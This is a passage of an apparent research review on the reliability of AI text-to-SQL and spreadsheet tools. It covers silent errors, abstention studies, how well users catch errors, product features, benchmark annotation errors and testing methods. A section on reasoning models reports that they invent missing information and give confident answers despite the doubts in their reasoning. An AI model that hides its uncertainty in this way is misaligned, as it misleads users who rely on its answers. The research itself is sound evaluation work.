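### Why repeated queries agree on a wrong answer

Comparing the queries a model writes for the same question reveals mistakes only if those mistakes vary. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may write different queries when several are similarly likely. But if it makes the same wrong assumption every time, the queries will all return the same wrong answer.

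Suppose a tool writes eight queries for "What were February sales?" The model has a 98% chance of choosing the amount paid by order date each time. The chance that all eight queries use this reading is:

$$
0.98^{8} \approx 0.85
$$

The tool then reports complete agreement on 500 in 85% of cases. That rate is the same whether the user meant the amount paid or the list price, because the 98% measures what the model usually does, not what the user meant.

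Richardson found that agreement among the model's eight attempts was less informative for simple queries than for complicated ones, with ranking scores of 63.8% and 69.0%. On simple queries, the model often repeated the same mistake in every attempt. When the SQL needed one query inside another, the attempts differed more visibly and agreement was much more informative, with a ranking score of 80.4%.

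A separate judge can detect that a query calculates the wrong thing, and its advantage over agreement was larger on the simple queries. But different models tend to default to the same reading of an ambiguous question, as they did in ABISS, so the judge can interpret the question the same way as the first model. Even two judges could therefore approve a query for the amount paid when the user meant the list price.

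### Does reasoning training make models worse at refusing?

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. If every training problem has an answer, training never rewards the model for declining but sometimes rewards it for guessing.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 models handled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. These included questions with false premises and mathematics problems with essential information removed. The questions were general, not about tables.

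Two models with reasoning training refused unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science. Letting these two models reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable questions, but usually left refusal unchanged or made it worse.

The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. A model might identify missing information in a problem, then invent it and give a definite result. Instructions about when to refuse helped and added few unnecessary refusals.

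*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same problem in newer models. It compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions, and the reasoning models tended to do worse. Their reasoning was at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, but it did not lead them to refuse. Training them to reason more efficiently made them better at abstaining.

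Other researchers have changed what the training rewards. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions when it could, and otherwise to refuse and name the missing information. The model was much better at refusing unanswerable questions than before, and still did well on answerable ones. Rewarding the explanation is sensible because PremiseSQL showed that models can refuse for the wrong reason.

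In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained a model to refuse unanswerable questions using a single problem, which asked for the cost of a payphone call but left out the initial price. They told one copy of the model to answer if possible and otherwise refuse, then trained a second copy, without that instruction, to imitate the first. After ten training steps, the second copy also refused unanswerable questions in history and science. When Li and Gu restored the missing price and repeated the training, refusal did not improve, so the effect depended on the missing information.

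Their results for Qwen3-4B also show what the instruction could do without any training:

| Version | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| After training on one problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Training gives the best overall result on Li and Gu's test, where more than half of the questions are unanswerable. If only 20 of every 100 questions were unanswerable, the trained model and the original model with the instruction would each handle about 87 correctly. The trained model would make about two more correct refusals but give about three fewer correct answers. If these results carry over to tables, a company whose users mostly ask answerable questions could do as well by adding two sentences to the prompt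 as by training the model.

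## Can the person asking tell that an answer is wrong?

When a tool neither asks for clarification nor refuses, the user is the last person who can catch a mistake. Suppose someone asks for February sales, meaning the total paid for orders placed in February, and the tool replies "February sales were 650." The tool Counted orders by ship date, but the figure by order date was 500. The user will notice the error only if the tool shows more than this answer and they read it, or if they already know roughly what the figure should be.

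### Two studies from 2023

In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) watched 24 people solve three spreadsheet problems with an Excel add-in. The add-in sent each request to an early code-writing model from OpenAI, ran the pandas program the model wrote, and showed users the result but never the code.

For half the participants, the add-in restated each program as numbered steps in plain language that they could edit and run again. The other half got general guidance, such as a reminder to break the task into steps and specify the type of result they expected.

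One task was to count New Orleans's Super Bowl wins, but the model sometimes counted the games played in New Orleans instead. The program's first step then read "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", and one participant with little programming experience immediately saw that it should have used the column of winners.

An ordinary program, not a language model, wrote these steps by analysing the code and describing each operation in a standard phrase. When the researchers gave the steps back to the model as a new request, its second program returned the same result as the first about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, a user who corrected one step might have unintentionally changed something else too.

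Liu and colleagues catalogued what went wrong in 293 attempts. Only 55 of them (19%) ended with no code or a crash. The table shows how some of the other failures would look with the orders table:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong input column | The user wants orders placed in February, and the program filters by `ship_date` |
| Extra column | The user wants each customer's total paid, and the result also includes the total list price |
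| Missing column | The user wants both totals, and the result has only one |
| Partial answer | The user wants unpaid orders from the South, and the program returns all orders from the South |
| Wrong method for a step | To count the days until shipping, the program subtracts day numbers, so 28 January to 2 February gives −26 |
| Invented values | The program contains a typed list of totals instead of adding up the column |

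Everyone finished all three tasks, and the plain-language steps did not reduce the number of attempts. On the third task, people who had the steps averaged 4.5 attempts, compared with 2.4 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The steps did help people recognise a partly correct answer. Participants who had them moved on from such an answer to the next part of the task 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group.

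We can't learn from this study how often people accept a wrong answer, because its tables had only about 25 rows, few enough to check by eye, and the participants themselves decided when a task was complete.

In *Conversational Challenges in AI-Powered Data Science*, Chopra, Singha and colleagues (2023) observed 14 professional data scientists using ChatGPT on a file of emergency calls. One task was to split a column into borough, dispatch area and zip code, but some rows had no zip code. Participants whose code ran without an error never noticed the missing zip codes. The paper lists 11 of the 14 in this group, but it also lists two of those 11 among the people who received code that would not run, so the exact number is uncertain.

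Counting the blanks with one line of pandas would have revealed the problem. But the participants spent less than a tenth of their time checking code, and all of them skipped ChatGPT's explanation when the response contained code. They looked more closely when code crashed, and one planned to read the explanation only if the code failed.

### What people miss when they can read the query

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) counted the wrong answers that people with SQL skills did not catch. Twenty analysts and graduate students each answered 12 BIRD questions. Half wrote the SQL themselves, and half used a commercial tool, based on GPT-4o, that displayed an editable query beside the question. Every question came with a hint naming the relevant columns, which removed much of the usual ambiguity.

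| Final answers | With the tool | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 (46%) | 77 (64%) |
| Wrong, but the query ran and gave a plausible result | 34 (28%) | 26 (22%) |
| Wrong in another way, usually with a visible failure | 31 (26%) | 17 (14%) |

People with the tool took 31% less time per question. The gap in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Eleven of the tool's visible failures came from one session in which it kept timing out.

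The middle row matters most here. These were final answers, submitted after whatever checking the participants did. For example, when asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that also matched surnames such as Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. People who wrote their own SQL also submitted plausible wrong answers, so the difficulty of spotting them isn't specific to AI.

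Users can also sound satisfied when an answer is wrong. Ipeirotis and Zheng analysed the spoken comments of 11 participants, four of whom used the tool. Those four said something positive during 23 tasks and got 10 of those tasks wrong. Confusion was a better sign of a wrong answer, since they solved 31% of the tasks on which they sounded confused and 67% of the rest. These figures are only suggestive because the group was so small.

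The study does not show what share of the model's mistakes participants caught, because the researchers had no record of the queries before participants edited them.

### Does following each step help?

A tool can also involve the user while it works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an Excel assistant that pauses after each important change, shows the formula and its source cells, and explains the step. Sixteen people used both PISTA and a simpler version that made all the changes at once and then summarised them.

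| | PISTA | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Relevant points when explaining what the assistant did | 4.4 | 2.9 |

Participants clearly understood the work better with PISTA, but their results were hardly any better. Most were careful users, with 69% saying they double-check AI calculations by hand. One participant trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check thoroughly, which could cancel out some of the benefit.

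In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026), ten biologists used Anthropic's Claude Science to analyse their own images of tissue, so they had evidence to check the results against. All ten inspected images to assess the results, and four opened data or results in a separate image viewer called napari. The assistant produced 75 charts and images, none of them interactive. One person took 24 minutes to get a working view after the first attempt failed.

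This kind of check can catch a misreading that a review of the assistant's explanation would miss, because the image doesn't depend on the assistant's work. For the orders table, a user could check the answer against an invoice list or last month's accounts. A user who knows that the accounts show 500 for February will question an answer of 650 without reading any code.

Studies of query explanations have had mixed results. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe SQLucid, which combines editable plain-language explanations of a query with visual highlights. In a test with 30 people, SQLucid users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for users of two older systems. But they also describe a study by Ning and colleagues in which step-by-step explanations, diagrams and dialogue did not significantly improve accuracy or speed compared with editing the SQL directly. The two older systems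 in the SQLucid test were also aids for users, so the test does not show how SQLucid compares with direct editing.

Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hugie and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI's recommendations, correct or not. They also cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts gave more weight to an inaccurate AI estimate when it agreed with their own initial error. Neither experiment involved questions about tables, but a manager who already believes that February brought in about 650 could likewise give more weight to a wrong answer that matches.

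### What products do with unclear questions

The documentation for commercial tools describes what they can display and when they may ask for clarification or refuse to answer, but it does not show that users catch more errors as a result.

A reply from Genie can include the source tables, a summary, the filters and the SQL query, according to Databricks' *Use a Genie space to explore business data*. Users can expand a section on how Genie interpreted the question, and must click to see the code. If Genie can't answer, it "might" ask for clarification or explain that it doesn't have enough information. The guide's example is a question about how many customers "churned", which requires a definition of churn.

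The same guide lists "Which sales regions generated the most profit?" among the questions that Genie can answer. Genie can answer it only if the company's data includes profits or costs, and the orders table has neither.

Snowflake's Cortex Analyst relies partly on rules that each company writes, which cover only the gaps that their author foresaw. Under the example rules in Snowflake's *Custom instructions in Cortex Analyst*, it asks for a product type if the user hasn't given one, and rejects questions about salaries with a message that the information isn't available. According to Snowflake's *Specifying custom instructions in semantic views* (2026), companies have also been able to include rules for classifying questions in a "semantic view", a description of the data in business terms, since January 2026.

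When a question is ambiguous, the system asks the user to restate it and offers suggestions, Snowflake's head of AI has said, according to AIM Research's *Snowflake's AI Tool Promises to Make Your Data Talk*. However, the tool may also suggest questions that the data can't answer. Snowflake's *Onboarding questions in Cortex Analyst* gives this warning about the sample questions shown to new users, which a language model writes if the company has not supplied approved queries.

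In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype of Plan Mode in Copilot in Excel before Microsoft released it. The user has to switch it on. The assistant then asks clarifying questions if the request seems ambiguous, and proposes a plan of up to seven sentences before it changes the workbook. If the user skips a question whose answer matters, the assistant states its assumption in the plan.

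The 24 participants answered 88 of the 99 questions the assistant asked, but only 10 changed the first version of the plan. Two edited its text directly, although 14 praised the ability to do so. Most preferred Plan Mode to working without a plan, but their finished workbooks were much the same either way.

This study offers little evidence about catching errors, because its tasks, such as planning a household budget or choosing a film, were matters of taste. Kumar and colleagues told the assistant to leave low-level details out of the plan. For a question about sales, a model might well omit the choice of date column as such a detail, which could hide an error from the person asking.

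### Definitions and approved queries

The other two aids are meant to prevent a wrong reading. One is a semantic layer, a set of business definitions that someone writes in advance and the tool applies when a user's words match them. In Databricks' *Tune Genie Agent quality*, these include measures such as a "win rate", filters such as "high-value orders", and fields such as the size of a deal. Each has a formula and a list of synonyms. Databricks recommends formulas over written instructions because Genie applies a formula exactly but has to interpret text.

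For the orders table, a company could define "sales" as the sum of `paid` and state that months refer to `order_date`. It could also hide `ship_date` from Genie. That would prevent the misreading, but Genie could no longer answer questions about shipping.

An approved query is complete SQL that an expert has written or checked for an expected question. Databricks' Genie can label an answer as verified if it uses the exact text of an approved query that has a blank for the user to fill in, such as the month. Databricks warns that Genie occasionally matches a question to the wrong query, and advises users to read the details.

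Snowflake uses approved queries more loosely, drawing on them when it writes SQL for similar questions, according to its *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository*. Recording who verified a query is optional. The response sent to the application includes which query was used, but users see this only if a developer chose to display it.

None of these pages gives a figure for how many errors the definitions, labels or displays help users catch. AIM Research's headline puts Cortex Analyst's accuracy at 90%. Even at that rate, one answer in ten would be wrong, and the figure doesn't measure how many of those a user would notice.

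### Who would notice the ship date?

The table below applies each aid to the reply "February sales were 650". These are predictions from how the aids work, not measurements.

| Aid | What it would show | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Code | `ship_date` in the line that selects the rows | People who open the code and can read it |
| Program restated as steps | "Select rows where ship_date is in February" | Anyone who reads the steps |
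| List of filters | `ship_date` from 1 to 28 February | Anyone who looks at the filters |
| Stated reading | "By ship date", if the model mentions it | Anyone who reads the sentence |
| Plan | Perhaps only "Add up February sales" | Possibly nobody |
| Business definition | Nothing, unless the tool displays it | The person who wrote or reviews the definition |
| Approved query | A label, with details a click away | The expert, or a user who opens the details |

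If the program filters by `ship_date`, a restatement generated from the code has to include that filter, whereas a model summarising its own answer can leave the date out or describe it wrongly. The earlier summary, for example, confused the month of an order with the month of payment.

Even an accurate restatement helps only a user who knows that the choice of date matters. Someone who has never thought about late shipments may read "by ship date" without questioning it. Adding that the total by order date is 500 would make the difference easy to see.

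If the company's definition of sales specifies the order date and the tool applies it, this mistake doesn't happen. But if the definition's author chose the ship date by accident, everyone gets 650, the same error recurs every month, and nobody sees conflicting figures that would reveal it. An approved query can also mislead if the tool uses it for the wrong question. For example, an expert may have approved a query for the value of goods shipped each month, and the tool may use it to answer a question about sales. The user then sees 650 labeled as approved and has less reason to check it.

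### Is human review enough?

Databricks tells users to check the accuracy of Genie's responses, and there is a good argument for relying on them. Only the user knows what they meant, and the two-date problem takes seconds to settle once they see it. The question is how many errors they would have to catch. If *s* is the share of answers with a silent error and *d* is the share of those errors that the user detects, then:

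$$
\text{share of silent errors that remain} = s \times (1 - d)
$$

In the BIRD-Persona tests, roughly a quarter of the answers were silent errors. A user who catches half of these errors still accepts a wrong answer about one time in eight. To reduce that rate to 1%, the user would have to catch 96% of them. A better model or a clearer question makes silent errors less common, but people may also become less watchful when there are fewer errors.

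The available studies give no reason to expect people to detect anywhere near 96% of wrong answers. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment, people who knew SQL, had the query in front of them and had a hint about the columns still submitted plausible wrong answers to 28% of the questions. They were paid the same whatever their accuracy, so they may have been less careful than people with something at stake. But many buyers of these tools can't read SQL, and the experiment did not include them.

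Users are probably more likely to catch a wrong answer when they can compare it with something the tool did not produce, as the biologists did. For February sales, that could be a bank statement or a few orders added up by hand. Without such a comparison, users can judge how the tool interpreted the question only from the explanation it gives. For figures that people request every month, it makes more sense to have someone who understands both date columns check the definition once than to expect every user to notice when an answer uses the wrong date.

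## How should such a tool be tested?

Users miss many silent errors, so an organisation needs to know how often a tool makes them before relying on its answers. Published scores give only a rough idea, because most measure execution accuracy, which counts some wrong programs as correct and some right answers as wrong.

### The right result from the wrong program

Suppose a test includes the question "How many orders placed in February came from the North?" The reference program filters by `order_date`, counts order 5 and returns 1. The tool filters by `ship_date`, counts order 2 and also returns 1. It passes, although it counted a different order. If the question had asked for the amount paid, the reference program would have returned 50 and the tool 200.

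Such coincidences can go unnoticed because Spider and BIRD compare each pair of queries on only one version of the database, as *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* points out. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, measured how common they are. Their program looks for a small database on which the two queries disagree:

1. It starts with tables of at most one row, whose values are unknown.
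2. It translates both queries into a logical formula, and adds the condition that their results differ.
3. A solver searches for values that satisfy the formula. If it finds some, the program runs both queries on them to confirm the difference.
4. If there are no such values, the program allows one more row per table and tries again, up to five rows.

For the question about the North, one row is enough, such as a northern order placed in February and shipped in March.

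Klopfenstein and colleagues applied this check to ten text-to-SQL systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The leading system dropped from 71.3% to 58.8% and fell to third place.

The lower scores may be no more accurate, because the reference query itself may be wrong. The researchers examined 50 of the leading system's queries that disagreed with the reference. The system's query was wrong in only 26% of these cases, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. Most of the others had a faulty reference. One reference query should have excluded two laboratory codes, but a syntax mistake made it exclude only one. On BIRD's own data, it still returned the same patient's birthday as the correct query.

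SpotIt works only with SQL. For pandas, a tester can run both programs on a second copy of the table with different values. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, did something similar when they repaired BIRD questions. For a question about the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, the reference query sorted the lap times as text. Jin and Zhu added an eleven-minute lap, which a text sort ranks as faster than a two-minute lap, so that queries with this mistake would fail.

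### Errors in the reference programs

Several teams have audited BIRD and Spider for mistakes. Jin and Zhu used a model that checked each question by running small test queries on the database. SQL experts then reviewed everything it flagged and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere. One BIRD question concerned enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used a column that included kindergarten. A query in Spider 2.0 had latitude and longitude reversed.

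In *SALUS* (2026), Zhou, Colaco and colleagues checked 200 BIRD questions by hand, then automatically estimated the error rate for the whole development set. They had models from different companies write a query for each question and used a statistical model to combine the signs that the reference was wrong. They also list earlier audits, including those from SQLDriller and NL2SQL-BUGs, two projects on finding errors in SQL. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes another manual correction of BIRD.

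| Audit | Questions | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | BIRD development set | 7% |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set | 27% |
| Zhou and colleagues, by hand | 200 from the BIRD development set | 34% |
| Zhou and colleagues, automatic estimate | BIRD development set | 37% |
| SQLDriller | BIRD development set | 50% |
| Jin and Zhu | BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of 498 | 53% |
| Zhou and colleagues, automatic estimate | Spider development set | 27% |
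| SQLDriller | Spider test set | 38% |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow | 63% |

The rates differ so much partly because the auditors define an error differently. Jin and Zhu count a question as faulty if it is ambiguous or if its background note is wrong, even when the query is reasonable. Two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev show the effect of including such faults. According to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), the version that keeps the original questions and notes corrects 16.1% of the reference queries, while the version that also repairs questions and notes corrects 26.5%.

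An error in the benchmark does not always change a score. Jin and Zhu took a random sample of 100 BIRD development questions, corrected the 48 that needed it, and tested 16 open-source systems before and after. On average, 16 of a system's answers changed from wrong to right and 8 changed from right to wrong. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to a tie for first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh.

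CHESS had often been right when the reference was wrong, for example because the reference query counted the same item more than once. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had made this same mistake in two answers. It received credit for them on the uncorrected benchmark because they matched the annotators' error, and lost that credit after the correction.

With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of four to five points, so chance explains some of the movement, but probably not most of it. Before the corrections, the ranking on these 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, whereas the rankings before and after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32. A more serious concern is that the researchers revised the questions in several rounds to reach agreement with their reviewing model, OpenAI's o3, so the corrected set may favour systems that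 read questions the way o3 does.

Small differences between tools' BIRD scores mean very little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that two systems less than 5.09 points apart can't be reliably ranked, and the leading systems are only one to three points apart. *Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026) points out that it also matters which release of the benchmark a score comes from. BIRD's makers published a revised development set in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues found in their sample of 200.

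These audits cover SQL, but a pandas benchmark built from the same questions inherits the errors unless its makers fix them, as BIRD-Python tried to do.

### Right answers that the scoring program rejects

A correct reference query can still be too narrow. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) gives an example from BIRD in which a system may identify the right record but fail because it returns a name where the reference returns an ID. It recommends accepting several reference queries for each question.

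SemEval-2025 Task 8, the dataframe competition, shows how much strict scoring can matter even when the answers are short. The test had 522 questions about 15 tables. The scoring program was fairly lenient. For example, it accepted "Yes" for true and cut numbers off after two decimal places before comparing them.

*AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (Evangelatos, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system among those that used commercial models. The system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pandas code and scored 85.63% on the full tables. The score rose to 89.85% after human reviewers checked the answers.

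That is a difference of 22 answers. The scoring program had marked 75 answers wrong, so the reviewers' corrections removed about 29% of the system's apparent errors. On a version of the test with at most 20 rows per table, the score rose by only five answers, from 87.93% to 88.89%. A team should therefore read the failed answers before changing its tool.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Execution accuracy gives zero for a wrong answer and zero for a refusal, so a tool loses nothing by guessing. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, instead subtract a penalty *c* for every wrong answer. With *N* questions, the score is:

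$$
\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct answers} + \text{justified refusals} - c \times \text{wrong answers}}{N}
$$

An answer to an unanswerable question always counts as wrong. Over-refusal adds nothing and costs nothing.

The penalty determines how confident a tool should be before it answers. Suppose that a question is certainly answerable and the tool has a probability *p* of getting it right. Answering pays on average if *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means:

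$$
p > \frac{c}{1+c}
$$

The tool should answer if its confidence is above 50% when the penalty is 1, or above 91% when the penalty is 10.

Lee and colleagues tested 14 methods on four text-to-SQL datasets, using penalties of 0, 10 and the total number of questions. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, so a system that refused everything would score 50% at any penalty. With a penalty of 10, only two of the 56 results were above 50%, and one of those came from a system that answered a single question and refused the rest.

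One typical mistake involved a database that recorded attendance at shows but not venue capacity. When asked for the average "attendance capacity", a system returned the average attendance, 1,326.4.

The methods used T5 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old, so their scores are weak evidence about current tools. Lee and colleagues call any system with a penalised score above zero deployable, but a tool that refuses every question also scores above zero. A test should therefore compare a tool's penalised score with the score from always refusing. It should also include ambiguous questions, which Lee and colleagues left out.

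### A test with 100 questions

The following invented test has 60 answerable questions, 20 ambiguous ones and 20 unanswerable ones. A correct answer or a justified refusal scores 1, an unnecessary refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. An ambiguous question counts as correct if the user gets the result they meant, whether the tool guessed it, asked for clarification first or showed both readings with clear labels.

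| Questions | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 answerable | 54 right, 6 wrong | 48 right, 3 wrong, 9 refused |
| 20 ambiguous | 10 right, 10 wrong | 16 right, 4 wrong |
| 20 unanswerable | 20 answered | 15 refused, 5 answered |
| Score | 64 − 36 = 28 | 79 − 12 = 67 |

Tool A answers every question. On a benchmark with only answerable questions, it would get 90% correct and Tool B would get 80%. But on the full test, which also includes unanswerable questions, Tool A gives three times as many wrong answers as Tool B.

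The result depends on the mix of questions. Tool A comes out ahead once more than about 95% of users' questions are answerable, assuming that each tool's performance within each group stays the same and that the remaining questions are split evenly between ambiguous and unanswerable. Tool A would then be a reasonable choice for a team of analysts who know the table well and phrase their questions precisely.

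The size of the penalty also matters. With a penalty of 10, Tool A scores −296 and Tool B scores −41. A tool that refused all 100 questions would score 20, so neither tool would be good enough for work in which one wrong answer outweighs ten right ones. Tool B scores higher than a tool that refuses everything only if the penalty is below about 4.9.

### Checks that need no reference answer

Writing reference programs takes time, and nobody has one for a question a user asks for the first time. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as it should. *MT-Teql* (2020), an early application to text-to-SQL, explains the idea with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of *x*, but knows that it must equal the sine of π − *x*. If a program returns different values for the two, it has a bug.

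The tester can change the wording of a question about a table. Suppose a user asks about the orders table, "Which orders were for more than 150?", meaning the amount paid. The last two columns below show how many orders two programs return.

| Question | Expected | Program using `paid` | Program using `list_price` |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which orders were for more than 150?" | (starting point) | 2 | 3 |
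| "Tell me which orders were for more than 150." | Same number | 2 | 3 |
| "Which orders were for 150 or more?" | At least as many | 3 | 4 |
| "Which orders were for 150 or less?" | The rest of the 6 orders | 4 | 3 |

Both programs pass every check, even though the second uses the wrong column. Rewording the question can show that a tool is inconsistent, but it won't catch a misreading that the tool repeats every time.

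Yang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing*, turned this idea into an algorithm with 17 kinds of change. It works as follows:

1. The model lists the tables and columns that the original question needs.
2. The algorithm takes versions of the question or schema with up to eight kinds of change, such as a synonym, an added detail or a different subject.
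3. The model lists the tables and columns for each changed version.
4. The algorithm compares the lists. For six kinds of change the lists should be the same, and for the other two they should differ. It reports any violation as a likely error.
5. If it finds no violation, the model writes SQL for the original question and for versions with nine further kinds of change. The algorithm runs the queries and checks the results in the same way.

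Some of these rules can flag correct behaviour. For example, removing a condition is one of the six changes that are supposed to leave the list the same. But if the tester removes "in February" from a question about payments, the model no longer needs `order_date` and should drop it from the list. The algorithm would report this as an error.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with five model setups on modified versions of Spider and BIRD. It caught 82% to 98% of the errors, but only 55% to 72% of its warnings were justified. These figures probably overstate how well it detects wrong answers in general. Together with the reported accuracy, they imply that only about 3% to 11% of the BIRD cases contained an error, far below such models' usual error rate on BIRD. The method also needs about twelve model calls per question. Stopping when the first checks find nothing halves that number with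 little loss of accuracy.

A tester who knows the data can get more from changing the table than from changing the wording. Take the total paid for orders placed in February, which is 500:

- Reordering the rows should leave the total at 500.
- Adding an order from April should also leave it at 500.
- Doubling every value in `paid` should raise it to 1,000.
- Moving a ship date from February to March should have no effect.

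The third check catches a program that uses `list_price`, because its result stays at 1,100. The fourth catches a program that filters by `ship_date`. These checks find errors that rewording missed, because the tester designs them knowing which columns should matter. They work for both dataframes and SQL, and a few lines of ordinary code can make the changes.

### How reliable are model judges?

Many tests have a language model decide whether an answer is correct. NL2SQL-BUGs, published in 2025, tests this ability by having a model detect whether a query means something different from its question. It has 2,018 expert-labelled examples and groups errors into 9 categories and 31 subcategories. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) reports that the best models were only 75.16% accurate.

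A judge does better if it can investigate by running its own queries. Jin and Zhu's reviewing model, which could do this, flagged 274 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, and the experts confirmed 228 (83%). They confirmed 89% of those it flagged in Spider 2.0-Snow. The model also found 138 of 161 errors that another team of experts had reported earlier. Its checks cost an average of $0.44 per BIRD example, which is affordable for a test of a few hundred questions.

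Several judges can be more reliable than one, at least for finding faulty references. Zhou and colleagues compared automatic methods, including their own, on 298 BIRD questions with labels checked by hand. Their system had an F1 score of 0.92, and a simpler majority vote among four models scored 0.89. Jin and Zhu's reviewing model, used without human experts, scored 0.84, and SQLDriller scored 0.65.

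The argument for voting depends on the models making independent mistakes. If so, and each model is right 65% of the time, all four will be wrong about 1.5% of the time (0.35 to the fourth power). The ABISS results showed that mistakes on ambiguous questions are not independent, so a vote can mark a reference answer as wrong when it follows a less common but valid reading. The judge should therefore receive a written statement of what the user meant along with the question.

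A tester can also measure a judge's mistakes and correct for them. Let *h* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The true accuracy is then approximately:

$$
\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - f}{h - f}
$$

Suppose people check a sample of answers and find that the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. If it accepts 65% of one tool's answers, that tool's true accuracy is (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or 60%. If it accepts 80% of another tool's answers, that tool's true accuracy is 80%. The uncorrected score is therefore five percentage points too high for the first tool and correct for the second. The correction is valid only if the judge's error rates are the same for both tools, so the sample should include answers from each.

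### Testing a conversation

*ConDABench* is a test with a simulated user and 1,420 tasks on data files, to be done in Python. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues built it from 338 published articles and notebooks about public datasets.

One example, adapted from a generated task, asks how closely the ratings of low-budget horror films follow their budgets. The article gives a correlation of −0.1259 but doesn't define "low-budget". To recover the missing definition, one model writes a program without access to the published answer. A second model, which has access, compares the program's result with the answer and gives hints, such as trying another cut-off. A further check keeps these hints from revealing the answer. When the result matches the published answer, the program becomes the reference. In this example, the program's cut-off is $1 million.

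During the test, the simulated user can see this program but not the answer. It gives the $1 million limit only if the tool asks what "low-budget" means. The conversation ends when the tool gives its final answer. This is a good way to test whether a tool asks for missing information.

The researchers' method of obtaining the definition is the weak point. A program that tries different cut-offs until the result matches may find one that the article's author never used. Human experts reviewed 275 tasks and found that 92.73% needed no correction, which is reassuring compared with the audits of BIRD. But a reviewer can't easily detect a wrong cut-off if it produces the published number.

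Dutta and colleagues use GPT-4o to play the user and grade the answers, but they do not test it, so no model grades itself. They found that newer models solve more of the tasks but are not necessarily better at those that need a long exchange.

### A test on one's own data

No public benchmark contains an organisation's own columns, definitions and phrasing. Building a useful private test takes a few days of work, mostly by someone who knows the data well.

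1. Collect about 100 questions that people have really asked, and keep their wording. Sort them into answerable, ambiguous and unanswerable questions, and record how common each kind is. If one group is too small, write more questions for it and adjust for the real shares when calculating the overall score. Include an answerable twin for some of the unanswerable questions, as *PremiseSQL* does.

2. Write down what would count as a good reply. An answerable question needs a result, and an unanswerable one needs a note of what is missing. For an ambiguous question, record the result of each reasonable reading and which one the person meant. Long requests need a list of criteria, including what the answer should leave out. A second person should work out some of the results independently, without seeing the first person's programs.

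3. Make a second copy of the data in which likely mistakes change the result. In the orders table, adding a northern order placed in February and shipped in March would do this for the question about the North. The correct count rises to 2, while a program that uses the ship date still returns 1.

4. Choose the penalty before seeing any results. If a right answer saves five minutes and a wrong one costs ten minutes, the penalty should be 2. For figures that go to a regulator it should be far higher.

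5. Ask each question in a new conversation, several times and on both copies of the data. A colleague or a simulated user answers the tool's clarifications from the written notes and volunteers nothing. Record how many questions the tool asks, since two tools with the same score may take up very different amounts of the user's time.

6. Compare the results with a program, then have a person read every failure and a random sample of the passes. Reviewing only the failures can raise a score but never lower it. If a model judge does part of this work, measure its mistakes on answers that people have already checked.

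7. When several different models agree on a result that contradicts the reference, check the reference again. In the SpotIt study there were 36 questions on which all ten systems had matched the reference on BIRD's data but differed from it on another database. The reference was faulty for 31 of them, and the systems were clearly wrong for only two.

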